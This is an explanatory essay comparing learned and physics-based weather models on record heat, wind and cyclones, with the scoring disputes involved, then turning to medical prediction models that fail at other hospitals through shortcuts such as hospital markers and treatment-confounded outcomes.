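The comparison has flaws that favour different sides. Zhang and colleagues scored learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Since they chose the records from ERA5, and the operational analysis was slightly less extreme in those cases, HRES may have had easier targets. The learned models had the advantage of ERA5 starting conditions, which used observations from up to nine hours after the forecast began, compared with three hours for HRES.

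With the operational variants, all models can be tested against the same targets, and HRES again did better, even though the operational GraphCast had been fine-tuned on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. But this test had more than six times as many wind records as ERA5, probably because the operational analysis has a finer grid and so resolves stronger local winds. Many of those records may therefore reflect the grid more than unusual weather. The heat result looks the most secure, because the two data sets have nearly the same number of heat records. Judging models only on extremes that happened can also mislead, but HRES still did better on cases where both it and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record.

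Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Smoothing could produce some of the same errors, since it also pulls forecasts away from extremes. But HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, when smoothing should matter least because there is little uncertainty to average over. The learned models therefore probably do have difficulty extrapolating, though HRES's finer grid may also have helped it.

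This makes the success in Dubai harder to generalise. Most of the records were probably local too, since a record June temperature in Siberia would be ordinary in much of the world. If networks could reliably apply patterns from other regions, they should have predicted these records better. Soil, altitude and snow cover may affect local temperature more than they affect heavy rain from a large storm, but neither study tested this. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data are less reliable.

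### Typhoons that turn suddenly

A forecast can also fail because an event is unusual without being unusually strong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, sorted 104 storms in the northwest Pacific from 2020 to 2024 by the shape of their paths. They compared position errors up to five days ahead for ECMWF's physics-based model and for Pangu-Weather started from ECMWF's analysis:

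| Path | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average error compared with ECMWF's | Largest mean error, Pangu-Weather | Largest mean error, ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller | 245 km | 277 km |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger | 400 km | 354 km |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller | 241 km | 403 km |

Typhoon Khanun made two sharp turns within five days in 2023. Pangu-Weather's error was 18.8% larger than that of ECMWF's model, averaged over forecasts from one to five days ahead. Pangu-Weather did about as well as ECMWF's model for the first day or two and worse after that.

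Xu and colleagues partly blame the small number of unusual paths in the training data. The looping storms count against this explanation because they were even rarer, yet Pangu-Weather forecast them much better than ECMWF's model did. The paper's other explanation is that learned models capture the large-scale winds that steer a typhoon better than the storm's inner structure, and that the inner structure matters more when those winds are weak. This is physically reasonable, but the paper is inconsistent about whether Pangu-Weather did better when the main steering system was strong or weak. With only 14 storms, a few bad forecasts could also account for the 9.4% difference. Two other learned models gave consistent results, but they were tested on the same storms.

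### Early warning from a single value

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models need further testing and development before anyone relies on them alone for early warning or disaster management. Their institution, KIT, adds in *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that underestimating extremes could delay or prevent warnings, and the researchers recommend running learned and physics-based models in parallel. This advice seems right for the models they tested, because the errors were largest for the records broken by the widest margins, and people are least likely to have prepared for those.

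All the forecasts in these comparisons give a single value for each place and time, with no probability. Suppose a city issues a heat alert at 40°C and the model forecasts 39°C. The city issues no alert, whether the chance of reaching 40°C is 5% or 45%. A forecaster could estimate that chance from the model's past errors, but errors from ordinary days would give too low an estimate if the model's forecasts tend to level off near the old record.

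For the same reason, these studies can measure how much accuracy the models lose on unfamiliar weather but not their calibration or overconfidence, which can be measured only from stated probabilities. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside Zhang's team, pointed out in Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026) that the models are also an older generation. Newer ones produce many possible outcomes for each forecast, and *Beyond the record* (2026) uses results from such models to dispute the claim that learned models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

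## Weather ensembles and the dispute over how to score extremes

Weather services use ensemble forecasts to estimate how likely a city is to exceed 40°C. An ensemble consists of many runs of a weather model, and their spread expresses the uncertainty that a single forecast of 39°C leaves out. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 runs, called members. If 10 of them exceed 40°C, the forecast probability is 20%.

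Learned models now produce ensembles too. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, generates each member by a random process called diffusion. FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2, is partly a deep ensemble because it combines four separately trained networks, and it perturbs each one to get more members.

In October 2026, three preprints used such ensembles to revisit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a physics-based model forecasts record-breaking weather better than learned models do. A fourth preprint, which Zhang co-wrote, examined why studies of extremes disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the forecasts.

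### What squared error rewards

Let Y be tomorrow's temperature, which is uncertain even given everything the forecaster knows, and let m be its average over the possible outcomes. The error of a forecast x is (Y − m) + (m − x). Squaring this and taking the average gives

E[(Y − x)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (m − x)²

because the remaining term, 2(m − x)·E[Y − m], is zero. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when x = m. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the inputs.

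For example, suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is a bell curve centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A perfect model trained on squared error would predict 41°C, and its errors would average zero over many such days. But the days above 40°C average 41.3°C, those above 42°C average 42.5°C, and those above 43°C average 43.4°C, so the same forecast is too low on those days by an average of 0.3, 1.5 and 2.4 degrees. This bias comes from selecting only the hot days, which discards the cooler ones that balanced them, and not from any ceiling on the model's output.

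*Beyond the record* proves this in general. If some outcomes exceed a threshold and others don't, those above it have a higher average than m, and raising the threshold can't lower that average. Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors grew with the margin by which records were broken is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that learned models treat old records as a limit.

The comparison with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run, is harder to dismiss. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison isn't like for like, because HRES gives one physically possible outcome and doesn't shrink towards the mean. But a run picked at random from a perfect ensemble would have no advantage on record days. In the example, such runs would also average 41°C, so their average would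 be too low by the same amount, and their scatter would raise the mean squared error on days above 40°C from 0.7 to 1.7.

The lower errors of HRES therefore need another explanation. HRES might forecast extremes too often, capture more local detail or resemble the data treated as the truth. The learned models might also fall short of the true conditional mean, for example if they extrapolate badly. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES exceeded ECMWF's ensemble mean in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member of a perfect ensemble would exceed the mean about half the time. In 2022, HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble.

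### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the extremes that happened also changes which forecast scores best. On days above 40°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average temperature of those days, which is always above 40°C. A forecaster scored only on such days should therefore predict more than 40°C every day, even in a cool week, because false alarms fall on days that aren't scored.

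Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. One remedy is to fix the threshold beforehand and score every day, including days when nothing unusual happened. Zhang and colleagues' main error measure covered only record-breaking days, but HRES also did better than GraphCast in their separate check on false alarms, so the dilemma doesn't undermine all of their evidence.

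### Scoring a whole distribution

Most of the new studies use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The squared bracket is the Brier score for the question "will the temperature be at most z?", and the integral adds up those scores over every possible z. The result is in degrees, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single value, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. Like the Brier score, it is a proper score.

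The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at a threshold, such as the old record, so only the probabilities above it matter. *Beyond the record* illustrates this with the 41°C bell curve and a record of 40°C. That forecast gives an 84% chance of a new record. Its threshold-weighted scores are as follows, compared with those of a forecast that rules a record out:

| Forecast | Score if the temperature reaches 43°C | Score if it reaches only 38°C |
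|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 41°C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| No chance above 40°C | 3.00 | 0 |

The bell curve receives a penalty of 0.60 whenever the record survives, whether the day reaches 38°C or 20°C, so false alarms make the score worse. A forecast that rules out records scores well on most days, but when a record is broken, its penalty is a full degree for every degree above the old record. The score remains proper because the threshold doesn't depend on the outcome.

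### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared four ensembles' forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. Two were learned models, WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and WeatherGen (56 members), which is the operational version of GenCast. The other two were ECMWF's ensemble and a version of it whose mean and spread the researchers had recalibrated using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the highest in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. They took ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth.

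| Ensemble | Records above every member, over lead times up to 5 days | Reduction in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records that happened per 100 forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) | 148 |
| Physics-based, recalibrated | 9–16% | 14% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 97 |

The first column covers only days with a record, so an ensemble can improve its score there by forecasting records too often. The recalibrated ensemble did this, which is partly why it matched WeatherNext 2 in that column. The Brier score also includes all the other days, and the learned ensembles did clearly better on it.

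The last column measures calibration. The physics-based ensemble was overconfident. Its spread was 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times, and records happened about one and a half times as often as its probabilities implied. The learned ensembles were close to calibrated on average, although opposite errors in different places could cancel out in that average.

In forecasts of the July 2022 heatwave in London, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while WeatherGen still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. In Brussels, the learned models initially forecast too much heat but corrected this closer to the day, whereas ECMWF's ensemble was too cool throughout.

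These results depend heavily on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. Google had fine-tuned both learned models on the operational analysis, so they may have learned peculiarities of that dataset.

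Weather stations offer a useful check, though both data sets already draw on their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. The learned ensembles entirely missed 50–52% of station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses must occur because a forecast for a grid square can't capture every local peak. Even so, a city that treated the hottest member of a learned ensemble as the worst case would have underestimated about half of these records.

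### Beyond the record, and the choice of truth

Many records are broken by only a fraction of a degree, so they only mildly test a model's ability to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* therefore measures depth, the margin by which a new record exceeds the old one. It expresses this margin in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month. The study compares four learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, against records from 1979 to 2021.

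With ERA5 as the ground truth, all four learned ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores for heat than the physics-based ensemble. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at a threshold two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, they were 2–10% and 26–46% better at the same thresholds.

This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks, because only 28 of the heat readings were that far beyond the record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they happened, so most of WeatherNext 2's gain came from avoiding false alarms on days when the threshold was not exceeded. That is a real skill, but it differs from forecasting an unprecedented heatwave when one is coming. On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than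 the physics-based ensemble's.

The reference data may also explain part of the false-alarm problem. The old records come from ERA5, so a model whose typical temperatures differ from ERA5's can appear to forecast records for that reason alone. Wessel and colleagues used a finer grid, the record itself as the threshold and the operational analysis as the truth, and found that the same physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records in the same year. *Beyond the record* also finds that, against the operational analysis, three of the learned ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's for heat at the old record. Their results usually improved again with depth.

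Results for cold were better evidence of skill on real extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the old record, all four learned ensembles reduced the part of the score that came from the 203 readings that fell that low. For wind, three of the learned ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the old record two days ahead. But ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than ECMWF's. GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast, was worse for wind throughout.

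The study then returned to single-value forecasts for 2020. It selected records in ERA5, kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the data used to measure the errors. Two days ahead, the root mean squared errors were:

| Model | Heat records, error against ERA5 | Heat records, error against operational analysis | Wind records, error against ERA5 | Wind records, error against operational analysis |
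|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

HRES was the worst model for heat when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues' main test used different references for HRES and the learned models, which corresponds to comparing an error of 0.87°C for HRES with about 1.4°C for the learned models. The test also gave HRES easier targets. When the operational analysis both defined the records and served as the reference for errors, the HRES error rose to 1.16°C, still below the learned models' 1.80 to 1.90°C.

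This weakens the earlier conclusion about heat. The wind result is more robust, because HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records whichever data set was used to select the events or check the forecasts.

### Mostly misses against mostly false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, held the data fixed and changed the score instead. They compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a model from Microsoft, on records in 2022, with ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Converting their miss and false-alarm rates into counts per 100 actual records gives:

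| Model | Heat: caught / false alarms | Cold: caught / false alarms | Wind: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind but also raised the most false alarms. Aurora forecast only 38 heat records for every 100 that happened, but about 70% of those forecasts were right. Which model is better depends on how much a missed extreme matters compared with a false alarm.

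Squared error computed only on record days leaves out false alarms, and it generally ranked HRES first for heat, cold and wind. A threshold-weighted squared error, which includes false alarms, reversed the ranking at longer lead times, where HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models.

That second score also treats misses and false alarms unequally. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold t, the penalty is (y − t)² for a miss and (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) for a false alarm. With a threshold of 40°C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39°C on a 41°C day and 3 for forecasting 41°C on a 39°C day. The conditional mean is an optimal forecast under this score, so the score also suits models trained on squared error. A city that fears a missed heatwave more than a needless alert has little reason to accept the score's ranking.

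HRES forecast 152 heat records for every 100 that happened, which can help explain why it did well on them. Over-forecasting explains less about cold and wind records, since HRES forecast roughly the right number of those and still generally had the lowest errors on record days. Either HRES had some real advantage there or the choice of ground truth helped it. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the operational analysis is closely tied to HRES and arguably favours it slightly.

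Their third score converts each single value into a probability distribution, using the fit that works best on the test data, and then applies the threshold-weighted CRPS. On this score, HRES no longer consistently beat the learned models. An analysis of the second score likewise suggested that all the models had similar information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had reached a stronger conclusion in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*: in forecasts for 2020, learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

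For a forecaster, this kind of score measures potential more than actual performance. The fitted distributions include only values from the data used to fit them. In the test, they could include a new record because it was in that data. If the same method were fitted only to earlier years, it would assign zero probability to the next record.

### Locating cyclones and forecasting their strength

Heat usually covers large areas and changes smoothly, which makes it easier to forecast than a tropical cyclone. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN and the operational GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on storms from 2025. For each storm, they turned the ensemble members' predicted positions into a map of probability density and scored the density at the storm's actual position.

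FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's average advantage in log density was 0.93, so its density was typically about 2.5 times as high. ECMWF had upgraded its ensemble to a finer grid in 2023, so this was a stronger baseline than the one in the 2022 heat tests. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

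At short and intermediate lead times, both learned models underestimated peak winds relative to the operational analysis, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The learned ensembles were also overconfident about the strongest wind at each location because their forecasts had too little spread, whereas the physics-based ensemble's had too much.

Some of this weakness may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the learned models' winds and pressures remained close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the stronger storms in the operational analysis. The models did reproduce the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for the analysis. It might therefore be possible to strengthen the winds without disturbing this link, though Chalumeau and colleagues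 didn't test a way to do so.

The researchers chose storms they knew had reached hurricane strength, so the study can't show how often FGN or ECMWF's ensemble forecasts a cyclone that never forms. Position scores also included only the ensemble members that produced the storm, on average 79% of members for FGN and 66% for ECMWF's ensemble across all 53 storms. Learned ensembles don't always forecast position better, either. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, a benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble forecast cyclone tracks better than the learned ensembles it included.

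### Whether the records were new to the models

The critics of Zhang and colleagues have shown that learning from past weather does not inevitably lead to poor forecasts of record heat. In 2022, learned ensembles gave better probabilities for such records than the leading physics-based ensemble did, and station readings support this. Zhang and colleagues' main observation about single-value models still holds. The older models and Aurora forecast too few records, so a user who takes their output at face value will miss many extremes.

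Both studies of heat records in ensembles used 2022 and included WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble. They are not fully independent confirmations, because an unusual year would affect both. All the replies are still preprints, while Zhang and colleagues' paper has appeared in *Science Advances*. However, its comparison covered only two years, and publication doesn't fix the problems with its reference data.

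A learned ensemble could score much better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records and still be unreliable, because the physics-based ensemble was itself overconfident about them in Wessel and colleagues' test. The networks' training data may also have included heat similar to many of the records. Wessel and colleagues took their old records from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, which could include hotter days at the same places. *Beyond the record* covers the missing years by extending the old records to 2021. A network could still have trained on similar heat in another region, as GraphCast had trained on heavy rain elsewhere before it forecast Dubai's.

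Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the original study, are now testing the newer ensembles, which they suspect have the same limit. A direct test would be to retrain a learned ensemble without the strongest events, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet. If its members all forecast that strong storms would weaken, as the retrained FourCastNet networks did, the ensemble could give a very low probability to the storm that occurred.

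## Medical risk models tested at other hospitals

Unlike the temperature of a heatwave, a patient's outcome depends partly on what people predict, because doctors treat the patients they think are in danger. A medical model therefore learns from outcomes that earlier treatment decisions helped produce. External validation, which tests a model on patients from a place or period not used to build it, can expose cues that hold at only one hospital, but it is much worse at exposing cues that come from medical practices common to all hospitals.

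### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of patients, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

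The warning came from another method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) noted in a later talk that patients with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

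The data could therefore teach a model

P(death | asthma, usual care)

but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs

P(death | asthma, sent home)

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die under intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a risk below 8%, the death rate among its patients with asthma rises to 20%. Testing the model at other hospitals first would not reveal the danger if they also put such patients in intensive care, because the death rate there would be 5% too.

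Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model suits health insurers, who want to predict deaths under usual care, but must be corrected before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The researchers reasonably assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule, because the networks fitted the same data better, but nobody had confirmed it. They knew several possible repairs, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without those patients. But they could not check the networks for similar rules that nobody had noticed, such as one that made pregnancy look protective because pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

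Rejecting the networks lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77, which means ranking many more patients wrongly. The loss isn't always so large. On the project's other data set, with 14,199 patients, of whom 11% died, the networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues returned to this data set with a newer readable model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each variable and a few for pairs of variables. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

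The readable model's curves again contained the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. They also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and to those without a blood urea nitrogen test, probably because doctors skip that test when a patient looks healthy. But a readable model only helps if the reader recognises a bad rule. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, whereas for chest pain, Caruana and colleagues could only suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explained the lower risk, and said that the rule needed further investigation.

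### Recognising the hospital

Networks that read X-rays are harder to inspect, so researchers have relied more on testing them at other hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia network that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example of shortcut learning. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

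| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other large site | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | (none) | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sites had the highest AUC on test images from those sites and the largest drop elsewhere, but most of that drop comes from an inflated score at the training sites. It reached that score, 0.931, only when the test mixed images from the two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, no better within either hospital than the networks trained there.

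At these rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate AUC in the mixed test match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model gets all of these pairs right if it ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked images by hospital alone, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify the source hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token was a strong clue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

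None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. For that, Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the sites:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
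| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The result at the training hospitals is strong causal evidence. The Indiana result is weaker because all five figures depend on the same 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the last figure (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

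Calibration worsened far more than ranking. The ideal slope on a reliability diagram is 1, but a network trained at Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 on NIH patients, and a network trained at the NIH had a slope of 10.4 on Mount Sinai patients. A difference in the rate of disease could produce much of this error even if the networks used no shortcut, as in the earlier example of an infection that became rarer. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates, 34.2% against 1.2%, comes from different labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility.

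The problem would remain even if a model were restricted to one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

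They also describe an X-ray version of the asthma problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then pass a test at any hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs already had tubes, but miss untreated patients in the emergency room.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Most of their training data had a more severe flaw than the one Zech and colleagues studied. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek and his colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that methods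 that can weaken a less extreme correlation don't work here. Last-layer retraining also failed in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with vehicles and digits when the training data had no exceptions to the correlation.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to audit them. They trained networks on each of two image collections and tested them on both. One collection combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The other took both its positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, though from separate repositories. For networks trained on one collection, the AUC fell from 0.992 on images from that collection to 0.76 on images from the other. For networks trained on the other collection,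 it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two less worrying explanations for this performance gap. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The published images might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were diagnosed by laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

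They then looked for the shortcuts themselves in three steps:

- Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.
- A second kind of network learned to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and back. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but often added or removed side markers too.
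- The researchers edited images by hand. When they gave a negative image the side marker from a positive one, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to 50%.

The last step is the most persuasive because it changes the suspected cue without changing the lungs. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The reverse swap had a much smaller effect, lowering the probability for the positive image only from 99.995% to 98.8%. Both figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can dominate a prediction but not how often it does. The team audited hundreds of trained models to account for differences between random seeds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

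DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at a second hospital may come from a shortcut that works there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either collection. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both places, a network that recognises men can score well on the external test without detecting any disease. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can cleanly separate how much of an AUC of 0.7 comes from signs of disease and how much comes from shortcuts.

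Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests data sets instead of diagnostic models. It uses "detectives", which are networks that can respond to one chosen property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only the shortcuts it tests for.

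Performance can also drop when the data are clean. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose images extended about eleven months later than the first set's. AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*).

The early networks probably did little harm. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, done a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. Several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but perhaps only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors could diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

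### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis risk model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives.

The model's first version was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its second adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but the model's problems came from the data and from the way hospitals work, so a neural network trained on the same records would have them too. DeGrave and colleagues' logistic regression failed in the same way as their deep networks.

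Outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had no need of a warning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that several of Epic's models, not only the one for sepsis, had lower and more variable AUCs in outside tests than Epic had reported.

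Epic's answer was a second version in 2022, which addressed several of the criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reports AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong had also led one of the outside tests of the first version, in 2021. The new study followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after the second version went live. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

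| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The second version's AUC was within or above Epic's range at three of the four systems and just below it at Michigan. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

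The other columns show why Wong and colleagues still want every hospital to run its own test. A score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alarms than it expected. The AUC is also a poor measure of how useful the warnings are. Emory had a much higher AUC than Michigan but far less advance warning, probably because more of its sepsis cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict but there is less time to act.

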